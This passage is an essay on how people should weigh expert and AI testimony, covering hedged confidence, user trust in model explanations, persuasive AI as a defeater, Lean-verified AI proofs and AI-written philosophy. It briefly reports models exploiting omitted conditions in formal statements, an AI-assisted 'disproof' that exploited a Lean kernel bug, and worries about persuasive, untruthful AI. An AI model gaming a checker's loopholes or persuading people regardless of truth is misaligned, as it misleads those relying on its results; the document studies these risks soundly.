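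The rule doesn't cover a doctor who says of a lump, "I think it's benign, but I might be wrong". Skipper excludes such hedged statements because they commit the speaker less firmly to the claim, and so usually give the listener less reason to believe it. A doctor who admits to not knowing what caused the lump can be more credible when saying it is benign, but the patient should be less sure that it is benign if the doctor expresses doubt about that.

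Skipper also suggests using the heuristic to spot experts who speak outside their field. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. If an expert has declined to answer questions outside their field before, listeners have some reason to think the expert isn't speaking outside it now.

Speakers who know that listeners reward humility can fake that too. If the bluffers in the example learn to admit ignorance of the cause 60% of the time, the patient learns nothing from the admission, and the patient's credence stays at 75%. If they admit it 90% of the time, the patient's credence falls to about 73%, and humility becomes a slight warning sign. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied more, even if its average was lower, so an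 adviser could try to seem more expert by varying it at random.

An admission of ignorance is harder to fake when the speaker stands to lose something by making it. Skipper imagines a friend who loves nineteenth-century technology and would be embarrassed not to know who invented the light bulb. If this friend freely admits not knowing who is president of Switzerland, that is little reason to trust what he says about the light bulb. In the same way, a surgeon loses nothing by admitting ignorance of an operation's history, but may lose the fee by admitting uncertainty about whether the operation would help this patient, so a bluffer is much less likely to make the second admission.

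### How people read AI models' answers

A language model can write "I am certain" as easily as "I'm not sure", and it has no reputation of its own to protect, though its developer does. How well its stated confidence matches its accuracy depends on the model and the question. Users' beliefs also depend on how they interpret its answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which the researchers could measure but users normally can't see. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their estimates were also worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

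Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Length works like a coached witness's fluency, and a model can easily produce it. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers respond to hedges, and hedges help them when they depend on something correlated with accuracy. If a developer added "I'm not sure" to answers at random, users would only become less confident in all of them.

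Many models now also display reasoning before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this invites people to defer for bad reasons. A display that runs "First, I identify the relevant variables" resembles a person thinking, so users may come to see the model as capable of making judgments for them. Lack and colleagues think users defer only if they also believe that the model knows more or reasons better than they do. Most of us wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a dose of medicine, even though other people can think too. But the displayed steps may not be how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

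The paper reports no new data. Its argument relies on other studies, many of them about older kinds of AI explanation. In one, clinicians saw AI advice with explanations that sometimes contradicted known medical facts, and some responded that "the model must know something I don't". This is preemption at its worst, because those clinicians set aside good reasons of their own. In another study, on skin diagnosis, explanations made laypeople more inclined to accept AI advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These results make the argument plausible. A direct test would be to show people the same answers with and without the displayed reasoning, and measure whether the reasoning raises their trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

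Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to explain their answers. This goes too far, because a patient who can't judge most of a model's reasoning about a scan can still notice if it gets their age wrong or assumes that the lump is new. But if the patient finds no such mistakes, they should be cautious about treating that as proof that the rest of the reasoning is sound.

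People could also check a model's sources, but they seldom do. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fewer than 1% of people who saw an AI summary in Google's search results clicked through to a source it summarized. Many of those searches surely didn't matter much, but clicking takes little effort, and a fluent summary gives readers little reason to think they need to check.

### Convincing arguments as a reason for doubt

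A patient who distrusts a model's stated confidence might decide to judge its arguments instead. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* presents a problem for this approach. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. These systems may well not be reliably truthful, because it is hard to train them to be.
3. If such systems are common, finding an argument convincing will be a poor sign that its conclusion is true.
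4. So people will lose much of their justification for beliefs they form by considering arguments.

The widespread use of persuasive AI would then be an undercutting defeater. It would weaken the link between how good an argument seems and whether its conclusion is true, without showing that any particular conclusion is false.

The evidence that AI is more persuasive than people is mixed. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, cites research suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* covers stronger results. Both raise the worry that a few companies could influence public debate by deciding what their models will argue for.

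The third premise seems too strong. Lawyers, advertisers and sophists have always made convincing arguments for false conclusions. If that were enough to defeat beliefs based on argument, no such belief would ever have been justified. The defeater would also apply to itself, since anyone who accepts it has been convinced by an argument.

We can avoid both problems by treating the defeat as a matter of degree. Suppose you find ordinary arguments convincing 80% of the time when their conclusions are true and 20% of the time when they are false. A persuasive AI convinces you 90% of the time whether the conclusion is true or false, and it argues for false claims as often as true ones. You start out 50% confident in the conclusion and can't tell who wrote the argument.

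| Share of arguments written by the persuasive AI | Likelihood ratio of a convincing argument | Your credence in its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% |
| 10% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |

A few people who can argue convincingly for anything do little harm. But when most arguments come from a source that can make any claim convincing, as a persuasive AI could, finding an argument convincing is almost no evidence that its conclusion is true. This argument about persuasive AI is weakened as much as any other, so a reader can accept it with moderate confidence without contradiction.

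The last row also assumes that you react to every argument in the same way. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models could change the beliefs of debate participants and audiences, but people were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. Greater suspicion helps only if it makes people reject more bad arguments than good ones, and someone who rejects everything that sounds like AI also rejects good ones.

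The defeater is also weaker when a reader can check each step. A persuasive AI can't easily make a false sum look right to someone who adds up the numbers again. The defeater is strongest when the reader can't check the important steps, as with the patient and the scan. In that case, the model's accuracy on similar scans is a better guide than how convincing its explanation sounds, as long as the patient learns about that accuracy from someone other than the model.

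## AI-written proofs and what checking adds to confidence

A mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, which a patient can't do with a doctor's reading of a scan. This difference became important in 2026 because AI models began to produce proofs faster than people could read them.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction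 Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts did not. The low withdrawal rate, three out of 722, is weak evidence that the other 719 are correct, because people could have read only a few of them closely in a day.

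### What Lean checks

A formal proof is one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That is how Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it. In Lean, the process works roughly like this:

1. A person or an AI model writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language. Many of the definitions it needs are already in Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
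2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language, citing theorems from Mathlib where they help.
3. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones.
4. The reader asks Lean to list the axioms that the proof relies on. The list exposes any step that the author skipped with the placeholder "sorry".

The third stage fails if a sign error breaks the argument. When Khaitan and colleagues formalized the solutions from their study of 100 conjectures, they found a sign typo in one of the source formulas.

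Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how confident they were. If Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, the model's stated confidence no longer matters, whether it was 60% or 99%. That confidence is still useful for deciding which manuscripts to check first.

### Whether it is the right statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but a model asked to settle it could refute it in one line, and Lean would accept the refutation.

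Lean code may also prove something other than a paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. A reader who assumes that "includes Lean code" means Lean has checked the main result will therefore be wrong in about 13% of cases. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved more.

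Some formal statements are very hard to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, because a mistake in one of the listed groups would probably make the classification false and so impossible to prove. A counterexample to a conjecture is weaker evidence that the conjecture was stated correctly, because a mistake in the statement may be what makes the counterexample possible.

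This happened twice in Khaitan and colleagues' study. One conjecture was that, for most values of an adjustable number a, an equation has only quadratic solutions under certain conditions. The study's version allowed a = 0, which turns the equation into 0 = 0, and the model chose that value and offered a function that wasn't quadratic. The study's version of another conjecture, about generalized surfaces, omitted the condition that each sheet count a whole number of times. The model stacked infinitely many planes ever closer to a base plane and gave them tiny fractional weights.

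Lean accepted both answers, and both were correct for the questions as written. The researchers counted them as failures because they didn't settle what the original mathematicians had asked.

To catch mistranslations, the researchers had one AI model turn each Lean statement back into literal English and another compare the result with the source. This audit found two faults in earlier drafts. One theorem left out a change of scale, which would have made one of its conditions vacuous, and another left out the fractional weights of the stacked planes. The researchers corrected both, and all 13 files then passed the audit. These included the two answers that exploited missing conditions, because a Lean file can match its English source without addressing the question mathematicians had in mind.

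### Assumptions added by hand

Mathlib doesn't yet cover all of geometric analysis. When a conjecture needed facts that Mathlib lacked, Khaitan and colleagues added them to the theorem as hypotheses. One of their proofs assumes a compactness result, so Lean verified only that the theorem holds if the compactness result does. Another assumes a lemma from a paper by other mathematicians, so anyone who relies on the proof also relies on that paper.

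Lean's list of axioms doesn't show these assumptions, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement. All the main theorems in the study rest on the same three standard axioms, so the reader has to look at each statement to see what it assumes. The counterexamples needed essentially no such hypotheses, so the Lean proofs for the two answers that missed the point were among those with the fewest assumptions in the study.

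### Bugs in the checker

The Collatz conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof, because of a different bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its programmers had adapted that part from the official kernel, so its agreement would have added little reason to believe the proof.

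Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a consistency proof, though that proof relies on the official kernel and on the consistency of set theory. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. For most readers, a misleading statement is a more serious risk than a faulty kernel.

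### Three readers of the same theorem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are mathematicians interested in a theorem from OpenAI's release.

Ana has only the model's assurance that its proof is complete. She depends on the model's reliability and on how OpenAI chose what to publish, and she has no good record of either. The conjecture study doesn't help much, because its forecasts came before the model had tried to find proofs. Suppose that 90% of the manuscripts are right, and that half of the right ones and none of the wrong ones come with Lean code for the main theorem. Then 55% of the manuscripts lack such code, including 45% that are right. If Ana learns that hers lacks it, her credence should fall from 90% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

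Ben hasn't read the proof, but he knows Lean accepted it and that experts have compared the Lean statement with the theorem. He can be almost certain the theorem is true. Unlike Ana, he doesn't need the proof's author to be honest, careful or well calibrated. He still depends on the people who compared the statements, wrote the definitions, built the kernel and ran the code.

Even running the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

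Most mathematicians are now in Ben's position with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and expressed "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). People who haven't read the proof can rely on a check that didn't require anyone to follow the argument, whereas in 1984 people who hadn't read de Branges's proof could rely on the mathematicians in Leningrad who had.

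Chloe has worked through the manuscript and understands why the theorem is true. Her reasons for believing it concern the theorem itself, and she could explain them to Ben or adapt them to another problem. But her confidence also depends on the earlier results the manuscript cites and on how carefully she checked the proof. If the proof has 200 steps, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of containing an error she overlooked, the proof is only about 82% likely to be sound (0.999²⁰⁰).

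So Chloe understands far more than Ben, but without Lean she should be less sure than he is that the theorem is true.

Ben shouldn't assume that the manuscript Chloe read is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was valid, but the English proof was still wrong.

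Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the English and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the English paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They say the Lean check hasn't shown the English proof to be right, without claiming that the proof is wrong.

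### Explaining the work on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires each submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

The rule tests whether an author understands a proof, not whether the proof is correct. Ben could submit a theorem that Lean had verified and be fully justified in believing it, yet be unable to explain the proof in the video. Another author might clearly explain a proof that contains a sign error. The video is also an imperfect test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote. Unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for.

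Understanding also helps with the work that Lean leaves to people. Someone who understood the conjecture about quadratic functions would see that a = 0 makes its equation empty and that the answer had missed the point. Mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that distilling its ideas will take years.

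### A field without a checker

Philosophy has nothing like Lean. In July 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that journals should therefore care who wrote a paper. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers have too little time and expertise to judge every argument on its merits.
2. So they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention.
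3. Human experts think better than language models, and their choice of words reflects distinctions they may not know they are making.
4. So the fact that a human expert wrote a text is evidence that its view is worth thinking about.

Schwitzgebel thinks this holds even if a model would have produced exactly the same text. An expert who merely approves a model's draft doesn't provide the same evidence, because people easily accept an imprecise word that is already on the page. He doesn't object to every use of language models in philosophical writing.

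The philosopher Dale Miller replies that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that human authorship hardly matters. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagrees, arguing that published papers vary widely in quality and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any reviewer.

Who is right depends on how accurate the review is. Suppose 30% of experts' papers and 10% of AI-written ones contain a sound main argument, and that each kind of review accepts 60% of the sound papers:

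| Review | Unsound papers it accepts | Expert's accepted paper is sound | AI's accepted paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 30% | 10% |
| Journal referees | 5% | 84% | 57% |
| Near-perfect checker | 0.01% | 99.96% | 99.85% |

(With no review, every paper gets through, sound or not.) On these figures, authorship still matters a good deal after ordinary peer review but makes almost no difference with a near-perfect checker, so Grumpy Logician has the stronger argument about ordinary review. This also answers another commenter, Matthew Braham, who asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be worth reading. It would, but Lean can verify such a proof, and no comparable tool can verify an AI's theory of consciousness.

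Schwitzgebel's third premise is the most vulnerable because it is about how good models are now. If models someday wrote sound philosophical arguments more often than experts do, the same reasoning would favor the models' papers.

His policy would also be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky notes that editors have no public way to verify that a person wrote a paper, so they would have to rely on authors' promises and their own suspicions. A byline is weak evidence of expert thought if authors can put their names on a model's work without getting caught. Journals could instead question authors about their arguments, as doctoral examiners do. An author who can answer new objections has probably thought the argument through, even if a model wrote the sentences.
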